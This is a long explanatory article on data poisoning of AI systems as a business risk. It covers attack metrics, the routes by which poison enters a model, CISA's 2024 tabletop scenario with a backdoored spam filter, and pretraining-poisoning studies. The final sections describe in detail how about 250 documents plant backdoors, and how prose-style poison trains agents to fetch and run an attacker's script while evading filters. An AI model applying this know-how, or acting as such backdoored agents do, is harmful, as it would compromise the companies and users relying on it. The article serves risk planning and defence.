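# AI data poisoning as a cyber risk to companies, and how risk planners model it

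## What data poisoning is and how companies plan for cyber risk

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, so that the system later behaves as an attacker wants. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, the part of computer security that deals with systems that learn from data rather than follow written rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots and office assistants.

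Companies now worry about data poisoning alongside ransomware, data theft and supplier failure. In mid-2026 the consultancy PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries about cyber risk. More than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put data poisoning in their top five, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026). This figure measures concern and doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

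For example, suppose a lender trains a model on 100,000 past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and uses it to approve new applications. An employee with access to the table finds the 500 defaulted loans that came through one broker and changes their marks to "repaid". At the next training run, the model learns that this broker's customers are safe, so it approves the broker's bad applicants. Its decisions on everyone else stay about as good as before, and nobody has broken into the model or touched its code.

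### The attack in formal terms

The clean training data, D, is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer for it. The attacker adds a set P of poisoned pairs, and the company unknowingly trains its model M on both. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker makes P from ordinary pairs. One function, T, alters the input and another, L, alters the answer, so that (x, y) becomes (T(x), L(y)). Either function may leave its part unchanged. At the lender, T changes nothing because the broker's name was already on the form, and L changes "defaulted" to "repaid". The poison rate is P's share of the whole training set, here 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%.

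Two numbers judge the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the n test inputs on which the attacker wants the model to misbehave:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ F(y, M(x))

F is 1 when the model's output is what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. It can fall in between when the outcome is a matter of degree. The other number is clean performance, the model's score (accuracy, for example) on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants F near 1 and clean performance almost unchanged.

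Overall accuracy can hide a high attack success rate. Suppose the lender tests its model on 10,000 fresh applications, including 50 bad ones from the crooked broker. If the model approves 45 of the 50, the attack success rate is 0.9, but overall accuracy drops by less than half a percentage point, which looks like noise. If the test cases come from the same tampered table, accuracy doesn't drop at all, because the false marks match the model's wrong approvals.

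Fendley and colleagues also define persistence as the attack success rate after somebody modifies the model, for instance by training it further on clean data. Persistence matters to any company that adapts a model it did not build. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which a backdoor survived both a user's fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task) and additional safety training.

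### What attackers want, and why review misses it

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a model that performs badly enough is unusable. In an early version, attackers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and spam filters that learned from it began to block legitimate mail. An attacker who only flips labels may need to poison a large share of the records to do this kind of damage, and the damage shows up in the accuracy figures that most teams already watch.

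Targeted poisoning changes a model's decisions on a few chosen cases or on one group, as at the lender. Those routine figures are little help here. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole subgroup.

A backdoor is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular signal, the trigger, is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In text, the trigger can be a nonsense string such as "cf" or something much less conspicuous, such as a particular sentence structure. The attacker normally has to tamper with the training data and then get the trigger into the finished model's input. The second step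 limits who could carry out the attack, but not by much where the model reads invoices or emails from strangers.

Having people check the data is the natural defence and can work against flipped labels, but clean-label poisoning evades it. The attacker supplies examples and leaves somebody else to label them, so every label is correct. Malware detection is open to this because anyone may submit a file to a threat-sharing service, where antivirus tools decide how to label it. In the clean-label version of one experiment that Fendley and colleagues describe, researchers tied a person's name to positive sentiment using sentences like "I like Joe Biden", correctly labelled "positive". A reviewer going record by record finds no error, because the harm comes from which records the attacker chose and what they have in common. Two standard automated cleaning methods also failed against clean-label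 attacks in tests on malware classifiers, although these attacks usually need more poisoned samples.

### Where poison gets in

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, uses text from all over the web. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy the domains behind some of them and change what the pages contain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies another route, in which third parties inject content into web pages on a large scale, and offers a way to measure how much of that content survives crawling and filtering. Larger models do not necessarily require more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 were enough across the model sizes tested.

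Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen, but much of the data comes from crowdsourcing or open-source volunteers, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these contributions are hard to vet. Papers differ somewhat on how exposed this stage is. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes it as more widely studied than pretraining and arguably easier to reach. The near-constant paper says an adversary could get in among the outside contractors who supply the data, but that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied.

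Attackers can also poison a model through routine retraining on a company's own business data, a route that gets less attention than it should. All three real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe happened this way. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify it. In each case the attackers counted on the system continuing to learn after its release. Fraud, credit and demand models often keep learning after release too, partly from the behaviour of outsiders.

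The remaining two entry points, retrieval and memory, involve no training. Many companies use retrieval, in which a language model fetches relevant documents from a store when it answers a question. Anyone who can write to the store can influence the answers, and researchers have shown that a single crafted document can be enough. Assistants also keep a memory between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), its own and others' assistants may store a user's preferences, details of past projects, and standing instructions. An attacker who plants a false entry in that memory can influence later conversations without taking part in them.

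Sources differ on whether these last two count as data poisoning. NIST's formal definition ties poisoning attacks to the training stage. Its taxonomy calls the corruption of a document store "knowledge base poisoning" but classifies it as indirect prompt injection, and it has no separate class for assistant memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, uses the term more broadly. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* includes manipulation of embedding data, the numerical form in which many retrieval systems hold their documents. OWASP's separate list for AI agents has an entry for memory and context poisoning, which its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) discusses. OWASP's boundaries are not clear-cut either, since its 2026 list for language-model applications, as SC Media reported, has separate categories for data and model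 poisoning and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the word "poisoning" is insufficient because the thing being poisoned varies. That seems right for planning. It is clearer to use "data poisoning" only for data that a system learns from, and "retrieval poisoning" and "memory poisoning" for the rest, if only because repair costs differ so much.

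| Entry point | Who usually controls the data | NIST's class | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's developer, drawing on the open web | Data poisoning | Retraining, perhaps from scratch |
| Fine-tuning | Developer or deployer, often with contractors | Data poisoning | Fine-tuning again from a clean copy |
| Routine retraining | The company that runs the model | Data poisoning | Return to an earlier version, then retraining |
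| Retrieval store | The company that runs the model | Indirect prompt injection | Removal of the document |
| Assistant memory | The user or the user's employer | No class of its own | Removal of the entry |

### Neighbouring problems

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads while in use, so that the model follows them. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. An email that contains the sentence "forward this thread to the following address" is an injection. It doesn't change the model, and its effect typically ends with the conversation. Memory poisoning often begins as an injection, but its effect continues after the conversation ends. A cybersecurity executive quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes a planted fact that an assistant recalls and acts on weeks later. He also says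 that, so far, mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique.

An attacker who can alter a model's parameters or its training procedure can achieve a similar outcome without corrupting any data. Both NIST and Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning. A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as somebody loads it, which OWASP treats as a risk beyond data poisoning. The defences here are closer to those for any other software: signed files, trusted suppliers, and a sealed-off environment for opening downloads.

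Ordinary bad data involves no attacker. Sensors drift, clerks mistype, and old records reflect old prejudices. NIST's taxonomy excludes such flaws, while OWASP's entry is looser and includes unverified data that leads to biased output among its examples. The distinction is hard to apply in an investigation because a mislabelled record looks the same whether the error was deliberate or accidental. Any count of poisoning incidents therefore depends on how the people counting separated attacks from ordinary errors.

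### A loss without a date

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by what they damage: confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether it is correct) or availability (whether people can use the system). OWASP classes data poisoning as an attack on integrity. NIST makes a slightly finer distinction, classing poisoning that degrades a model's general performance as an attack on availability. Under both schemes, the attacker causes the damage by corrupting data.

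Planners have had much more practice with ransomware and data theft than with data poisoning. Ransomware criminals tell the victim about the attack because they want to be paid. The attack has a date, and the loss runs from then until the systems are restored. Data theft is less obvious, but planners can estimate the loss by multiplying the number of stolen records by a cost per record for notifications, credit monitoring and claims.

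A company may be unable to date a poisoning attack or count the mistakes it caused. The loss builds from the day the corrupted model goes into service until the day somebody notices, and both days may be uncertain. Somebody then has to separate the mistakes caused by the poison from those the model would have made anyway. Poison forensics is a research technique for tracing a known bad output back to the training records responsible, but it starts only after someone has spotted the attack. A company that keeps no copies of its old training data could not use it.

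### How it turns into a business loss

Data poisoning harms a company most directly by causing wrong decisions, such as lending to the wrong people, sending stock to the wrong warehouse, or buying from a supplier that an assistant should never have recommended. If the model is meant to catch threats such as fraud or malware, the loss comes from whatever it misses. Poisoning can also set up a more conventional attack. Vassilev and colleagues mention coding assistants that suggest insecure code, and OWASP warns that a backdoor could let an intruder past a login check or leak data.

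Discovering the poisoning brings a second set of costs. The company may have to switch the model off and either do the work by hand or stop doing it. It has to find the bad data, retrain the model, and test it more carefully than before. Customers whom the model treated wrongly may sue, and a regulator may ask why the company wasn't checking. All of these routes to loss are plausible, and planners use them, but there is little evidence of how large the losses would be. NIST gives no figure for the money lost in its three real incidents.

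A company's share of these costs depends on whether it is the developer, which trains the model, or the deployer, which uses it in its business. With language models these are often separate organisations. The developer is exposed to poisoning through pretraining and its own fine-tuning, pays for the retraining, and answers to every customer that received the flawed model. The deployer inherits any poisoning in the model and usually cannot inspect the training data. Its testing options are also limited because, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), methods for detecting poison after training rely on access to a model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet does not have. NIST advises companies in this position to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output can do.

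A deployer still faces poisoning risks in its own fine-tuning data, document stores and assistant memories. Many companies also both develop and deploy models. A bank that trains a fraud model on its own transactions, for example, cannot pass the cost of poisoning to anyone else. This case deserves more weight than the publicity around chatbots suggests, because in 2025 NIST still described most industrial AI as older, predictive models like the bank's.

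### The planner's tools

Most large companies begin with a risk register, a list of possible problems, each with a rating, an owner and a planned response. An entry that reads only "data poisoning" is nearly useless because it could refer to any row of the table above. Finding an owner is not easy either. In the PwC survey, a third of companies had created dedicated AI roles such as a chief AI officer, while others gave AI risk to the technology function or the head of security.

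A risk scenario makes the register entry concrete by describing in writing who attacks what, how they do it, and what loss follows. For example, a dishonest broker corrupts the repayment data behind a lending model, and the lender approves bad loans for nine months. To write the scenario, planners have to answer questions they could avoid in the register, such as who can edit the repayment data and how anyone would find out.

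In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to an invented incident while a facilitator feeds them new information. The exercise needs no working attack and puts no live system at risk. It suits poisoning because the hard parts are matters of judgement. Someone has to decide when suspicion is strong enough to switch off a profitable model, and how the business will run without it. Markovic reports that only 39% of leaders asked had fully formalised plans for keeping critical operations running through a cyber incident.

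Planners compare cyber risks by estimating the expected loss per year from each scenario. They multiply loss event frequency, the number of times a year they expect the scenario to cause a loss, by loss magnitude, the cost of one such event. An event expected once in twenty years has a frequency of 0.05. Planners can then list the expected loss from poisoning next to the figure for ransomware in a budget. Years of insurance claims support the frequency estimate for ransomware, but the estimate for poisoning is mostly judgement, so a range is more honest than a single figure.

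Insurance transfers part of the loss to an insurer in return for a premium. It pays only if the event fits the policy's wording, and policies written for break-ins and outages may not make clear whether they cover a model that an attacker has trained to make bad decisions.

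## A poisoned email filter: the US government's 2024 tabletop exercise

In June 2024 more than 50 people met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to discuss how they would respond to a poisoned model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure, organised the four-hour session. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which works with companies to plan for attacks, led the discussion. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice took part, as did OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and several smaller firms that sell security products for AI.

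CISA did not release the fictional scenario at first. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told Axios only that it explored "threats we are seeing now" (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The agency later published the scenario on its page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. WaterISAC, a security body for water utilities, pointed its members to the document in a notice titled *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, so companies that hadn't taken part could run the exercise themselves.

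### The phrase in white text

In the scenario, a company has a spam filter newly fine-tuned on an open-source dataset in which somebody had planted a backdoor. When an email contains a trigger phrase, the filter marks it as benign, and this verdict overrides the company's other filters. The attackers write the phrase in white text, which the filter can process but the recipient sees only as blank space.

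In the notation of the previous section, an attacker could build this backdoor with a function T that inserts the phrase into phishing emails and a function L that changes their labels from "malicious" to "benign". The model then has to learn from emails that look malicious but are labeled "benign". They all contain the phrase, so the easiest way for the model to match their labels is to treat the phrase as decisive. Testing the filter on ordinary messages before launch would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

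The override causes much of the damage. Suppose that attackers send 1,000 phishing emails and that the company's older filters would stop 900 of them. If the new model could only block mail, not release it, the backdoor would let through at most the remaining 100. With the override, all 1,000 arrive. This is a fault in how the company connected its filters, and the company could have fixed it without knowing anything about data poisoning.

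The hidden phrase was an assumption made for planning, whereas the flood of emails that misled Gmail's filter actually happened. Still, experiments with text classifiers make such a phrase plausible.

### From the first phishing email to the dataset

The first sign comes on day 4, when phishing emails get through, but it is a weak one because every spam filter misses some. Suppose staff normally report 20 missed phishing emails a day. If the reports are independent, chance alone typically moves that count up or down by four or five (the square root of 20 is about 4.5). Ten extra emails with the hidden phrase would bring the total to 30, which a careful analyst might query. Three extra would be hard to tell from normal variation, and three may be enough for a patient attacker. The employees who receive the emails may well notice first, because a crude fraud looks odd to a person long before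 it shows up in a daily total.

Ransomware responders, with a ransom note in front of them, can spend the first hour disconnecting machines.

By day 5, the company has confirmed that the filter is the source. One day is fast, because investigators would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a wrong setting or a new model that is worse than the old one. The filter is an obvious suspect in the exercise because it is new. Investigators would not have had that clue if the attackers had waited eight months before using the phrase.

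At this stage of a ransomware case, investigators look for how the attacker got in. They have log entries, a stolen account, and perhaps a malicious program that a specialist can take apart to see what it does. A fine-tuned model, however, is a very large set of numbers, and no single number corresponds to "let this phrase through". It is more practical to test the filter from outside by feeding it emails and seeing which ones it blocks. For instance, an investigator can take half the text of an email that the filter wrongly passed and paste it into a phishing email that the filter reliably blocks. If the phishing email now gets through, the phrase is in that half. Narrowing down a 1,000-word message by repeated halving takes about ten rounds, or a few more if a cut splits the phrase.

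The company finds the poisoned dataset on day 8. Anyone who has the phrase can find the poisoned records with a text search, provided the company kept the exact version of the data it trained on. Open-source datasets change, and a contributor who added poisoned records can sometimes remove them later. A company that kept only a link to the dataset might search the current version, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that its training data was clean.

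A company's existing phishing procedure covers most of the remaining work, because the intrusion that the poisoning made possible is like any other. The company has to search every mailbox for the phrase, find out who clicked on what, and reset the passwords that employees gave away.

In a second strand of the scenario, staff download a malicious model. Responders can treat this much more like ordinary malware by identifying the file, finding every machine that has a copy, and isolating those machines. Combining the two problems makes the exercise harder in a realistic way, because a team that finds the malicious download first may blame it for the phishing as well and stop looking for another cause.

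### Switching it off and telling other people

By day 21 the board has had a briefing and the company has shut down the filter, up to 16 days after confirming where the phishing was coming from. Whether that delay is reckless depends on what the company loses by going without the filter.

A simple rule makes the decision to switch off the model easier to discuss. Let p be the probability that the model has a backdoor, L the expected daily loss from running it if it does, and c the daily cost of switching it off. Switching it off is better once p × L exceeds c, which means once p exceeds c/L. If L is $100,000 and c is $5,000 (both invented), the threshold is 5%, and the company should act on fairly weak evidence, well before day 5. For a model that approves loans or clears payments, c could be almost as large as L, in which case it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence. Few companies will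 know either number during an incident, but a tabletop exercise is a good way to find out who would have to estimate them.

Short of a shutdown, the company could remove the override, so that the new filter can block mail but not release it, or quarantine any message with hidden text. Blocking the phrase itself is the most tempting step but also the least safe, because someone who planted one phrase in a dataset may have planted others. Finding the first gives little indication of how many remain.

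In a ransomware case, the attackers have usually forced a shutdown already, and the executives' hardest question is whether to pay. Howard Foard, who runs wargames at the consultancy Booz Allen, tells Hurley in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that a typical objective for executives is to practise deciding whether to pay a ransom and whether an incident is material, meaning serious enough that investors need to know. A poisoned filter involves no ransom or deadline, but executives still have to judge materiality, and doing so is harder. After a ransomware attack, the security chief can tell the board how many machines are down and when they should be back. With a poisoned filter, the directors would want to know how many bad emails got in and whether the problem is over, and on day 8 the security chief might not know either.

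The company then has to decide whom to tell. Most ransomware cases have a local root cause, such as an unpatched server. Here the cause is a public dataset, so other companies may have trained on the same poisoned records without knowing it. They need the dataset's name and version, and the trigger phrase would let them test their own filters in minutes. But anyone who learns the phrase, including criminals who had no part in the original attack, can use it to send phishing past every filter with the same backdoor. Defenders routinely publish the fingerprints of ransomware files, which are of little use to an attacker. A trigger phrase probably has to go first to a small group, whose members somebody has to choose, while everyone else gets a general warning about the dataset.

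Most of CISA's stated objectives concern this last problem. The agency wanted to explore what information companies and government could usefully share about an incident in an AI-enabled system, and to find weaknesses in their response plans.

### What the scenario makes easy

The scenario includes no cost or probability. These hardly matter for discussing who should call whom, but a planner who wants to compare the scenario with ransomware in a budget has to supply both.

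A more serious limitation is that the trigger is a phrase, which investigators can find. Once they have it, they can confirm the fault, search the training data and count the affected emails. If the trigger were a sentence structure, there might be no string to cut out or search for. The investigation could then stall on day 5, with the filter malfunctioning on some messages for no visible reason, and the company would have to make the shutdown decision without learning the cause. I think that version would test management better, although participants might find it less satisfying.

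The company in the scenario can also fall back on an older system to handle its mail when it shuts down the filter. Many companies have a fallback for email, but fewer have one for a model that has replaced a team of people. If the staff who reviewed transactions by hand left two years ago, switching off the model means stopping the business it supports. A planner can test this by changing one line of the scenario to make the older system unavailable.

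The scenario describes a company that uses AI and has a bad filter and a worried board, but the companies CISA listed as participants were mainly AI developers, cloud providers and security vendors. Their staff know how models fail, but are less likely to know how a hospital or a regional bank would decide to switch one off. CISA evidently saw the gap, since it had already announced that a second exercise would include organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure.

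The objectives were also loose by the standards of people who run these exercises professionally. Foard wants objectives to be measurable, and a guide that Hurley cites recommends setting the success criteria in advance, including response times. CISA's objectives begin with verbs such as "explore" and "examine", which suits a first attempt but means that no team can fail. Brian Donohue, a security researcher in the same article, complains that exercises without a clear plan turn into "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", though he still recommends CISA's scenarios as a starting point. A company that borrows this one could add its own tests, such as whether the team can produce the exact dataset behind the filter within two hours, and whether anybody on the call has the authority to take the filter out of service.

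Consultants also like to build ransomware exercises from intelligence about the criminal groups active in a client's region. There is much less intelligence about poisoning, so a poisoning exercise depends more on its writer's imagination.

### A participant's doubts

In *Thoughts*, a short critique published after the exercise, participant josephtlucas praises the exercise and wants more of them, but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. A cloud provider, a security vendor and a government department each hold different information and have different reasons to keep it private. A broad collaborative group may also include a company's competitors, customers and suppliers. He suspects that channels for sharing already exist and that companies stay silent because the risks of speaking seem to outweigh the benefits. The trigger phrase illustrates his point, because a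 company could hardly share it with a group of that size and expect it to stay secret.

He also doubts that an AI security incident differs much from any other. He sees AI as a technique that spreads into existing fields, whose procedures are robust enough to adapt. He is right about much of the scenario, since the malicious download, the stolen passwords and the board briefing all fit into an ordinary response plan. His argument is weaker for the days between the first phishing email and the discovery of the dataset, when the team has to explain the behaviour of a system that nobody programmed line by line. An incident team without anyone who understands model training could lose weeks at this stage.

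Finally, he argues that security discussions dwell on prevention, while the larger gains come from detection, which means assuming that an attacker will get in and shortening the time it takes to notice, contain and recover. This suits poisoning well because public datasets are hard to vet in advance. For the filter, it might mean planting known phishing emails in the mail stream every day and checking that they get caught. This test would miss a backdoor unless a planted email happened to contain the trigger, but it would show whether the filter had become worse in general. Real phishing emails that reached an inbox could be added to the test set.

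### The playbook

The second exercise, in September 2024, simulated an incident in the financial sector. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted it. The participants, who this time included companies that use AI in their operations, tested a draft CISA guide. CISA's exercise page offers only the June scenario, so the financial one is little help to a bank looking for a script.

The guide appeared in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad contributed through the two exercises. The playbook covers what a company might voluntarily report about an incident or a weakness in an AI system, to whom, and what CISA would do with the report. It does not explain how to clean a poisoned model.

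Its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident closely follows the usual one for computer systems. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers other systems that the AI system enables or creates, and information stored on any of these systems. The poisoned filter qualifies because an attacker has damaged its integrity and so weakened the security of the company's email.

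Other cases are harder to classify. The words "without lawful authority" exclude honest labelling errors, but on day 5 the company can't yet tell an error from an attack. A company might also find poisoned records in a dataset before training on them. Whether this "imminently" jeopardises a system is debatable, but it may be the most useful time to warn others. A sensible internal rule would be to start the response when poisoning is suspected and let the lawyers decide whether the incident meets the definition.

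Companies that share threat information under the playbook rely on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. By November 2026 that law was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). josephtlucas described a perceived risk in sharing, which will grow if the law lapses.

### The programme since 2025

CISA promised regular updates to the playbook, but JCDC, the unit behind it, soon lost most of its support staff. JCDC has few federal employees and depended on contractors for its daily work. When a contract expired in July 2025, its contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10, according to a person who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA as a whole shrank by roughly a third from the start of 2025, Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), though the agency's acting director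 had told employees of plans to hire more than 300 people.

JCDC still exists. In May 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, named it among the partnerships he wanted to build on, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries* (2026) summarises the agency's new strategy, which includes "modernized planning and exercises" and a review of core services. But when the White House set up an AI task force that autumn, public discussion of it left out CISA, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. A company's response plan should probably not rely on JCDC for coordination.

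The US government has since turned to a related problem, the repair of software flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate these repairs (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). CISA helps to manage it. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse validates flaws found by AI tools, removes duplicate reports and speeds up the distribution of patches. This process suits faulty code, where one patch can serve every user, but it is poorly suited to a poisoned dataset, because each company that trained on the data has a different model and has to repair its own.

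Two newer exercises focus on AI as the attacker, so they offer little practice in deciding whether to trust a model that the defenders themselves depend on. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. The invented adversary used AI to launch cyberattacks too fast for people to answer (Jamison, 2026, *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders*), and the players worked on AI tools for defence. The research institute RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times with different players. In the game, they advised the US president during a massive cyberattack and learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it.

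NATO's Cyber Coalition, one of the largest exercises, focused on more familiar threats. Over seven days in late 2026, about 1,800 people from 34 countries defended digital versions of their national systems against ransomware, data theft and sabotage. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) described AI as "oddly peripheral" to the action. The Irish team, which included 18 people from the electricity company ESB, faced a ransomware threat to the power system.

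## The 250-document experiment: poisoning a language model during pretraining

The company in CISA's exercise chose a bad dataset and trained on it, but a company that buys a finished language model has no say in the pretraining data and gets any poison in it along with the model. This risk once seemed less worrying because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than most people could plant.

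In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, whose results undercut the argument. They pretrained 72 models. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they tried, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

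### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computing power. Larger models were therefore trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest training set held 6 billion tokens. They trained each of the eight resulting combinations of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

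A poisoned document took little skill to make. It began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary public document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, which read as gibberish. The researchers scattered these documents through the training text. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a model trained on enough of these documents learns that any token may follow the trigger. The backdoor works if the trained model writes normally until the trigger appears and produces gibberish afterwards. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because it shows in a raw pretrained model, while many other backdoors show only after further training.

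To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the two scores. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

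The team also tested a second kind of backdoor, in case the first result was a fluke. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its training from the halfway point, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their share of the text. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same batch (the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment), the attack required more of them. They guess that learning the association takes a certain number of separate adjustments. An attacker who scatters documents across the web spreads them across batches without extra effort.

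The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A company that fine-tunes on outside data therefore can't count on a large amount of clean data to offset a small amount of poisoned data.

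### What percentages get wrong

The researchers found that a poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the old assumption of 0.1% of the training data. Its last row uses a hypothetical training set closer in size to those of large commercial models.

| Training text | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
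|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (smallest set) | 0.007% | about 3,600 |
| 260 billion tokens (largest set) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (invented) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

Let r be the percentage that a threat model assumes, T the number of training tokens, t the tokens per poisoned document and N the number of documents that is really enough. The threat model then overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of

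(r × T) / (t × N)

The factor is about 620 for the largest training set in the experiment and about 24,000 for the invented one. If every document that reaches the training set costs the attacker $10 (another invented figure), poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model costs $2,500, whereas a planner working from 0.1% would have estimated $1.5 million. One person with a grudge could afford the actual cost, while the planner's estimate would suggest that only a government or a well-funded gang could carry out the attack.

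The percentage view also gets the trend wrong, which matters more in the long run. It implies that each generation of models is harder to poison than the last, so a buyer could treat the biggest model as the safest. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, the attacker's costs stay flat while developers accept more and more web pages into their training data.

It is less clear why clean text fails to dilute the poison. The researchers point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text they train on. It probably also matters that the trigger appears nowhere else, so even billions of clean pages can't teach the model that it means nothing. If so, the result may not carry over well to attacks meant to make a model output false claims about a widely discussed subject, since many web pages contradict those claims.

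### A more harmful behaviour, after safety training

A support chatbot that produces gibberish whenever somebody types a certain string is mostly a nuisance, equivalent to a small outage for the company. The experiment also didn't follow the pretrained models through the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into a product, and the team said it had not shown an attack from end to end. When the team continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

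*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that shares two members with the first, addresses both gaps. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poison. They then used only clean data to train each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so this one behaviour gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

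They tried two triggers. One was a run of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which stands in for the name of a target company. The attacker doesn't have to plant this second trigger, because it is already on the target's own computers. With poison at 0.1% of the training text, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent survived clean training. The agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path and 10.5% of prompts with the punctuation marks, but almost never on ordinary prompts.

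The form of the poison made a large difference. Some documents acted out a conversation in which the assistant obeys the trigger. Others stated the rule in prose, inside a made-up changelog or forum answer. With the file-path trigger, the stated rule produced the 92.7% result, while the acted-out conversations produced 3.2%. Documents that state the rule are also hard to filter out of training data, because prose about server maintenance looks like much of the legitimate web.

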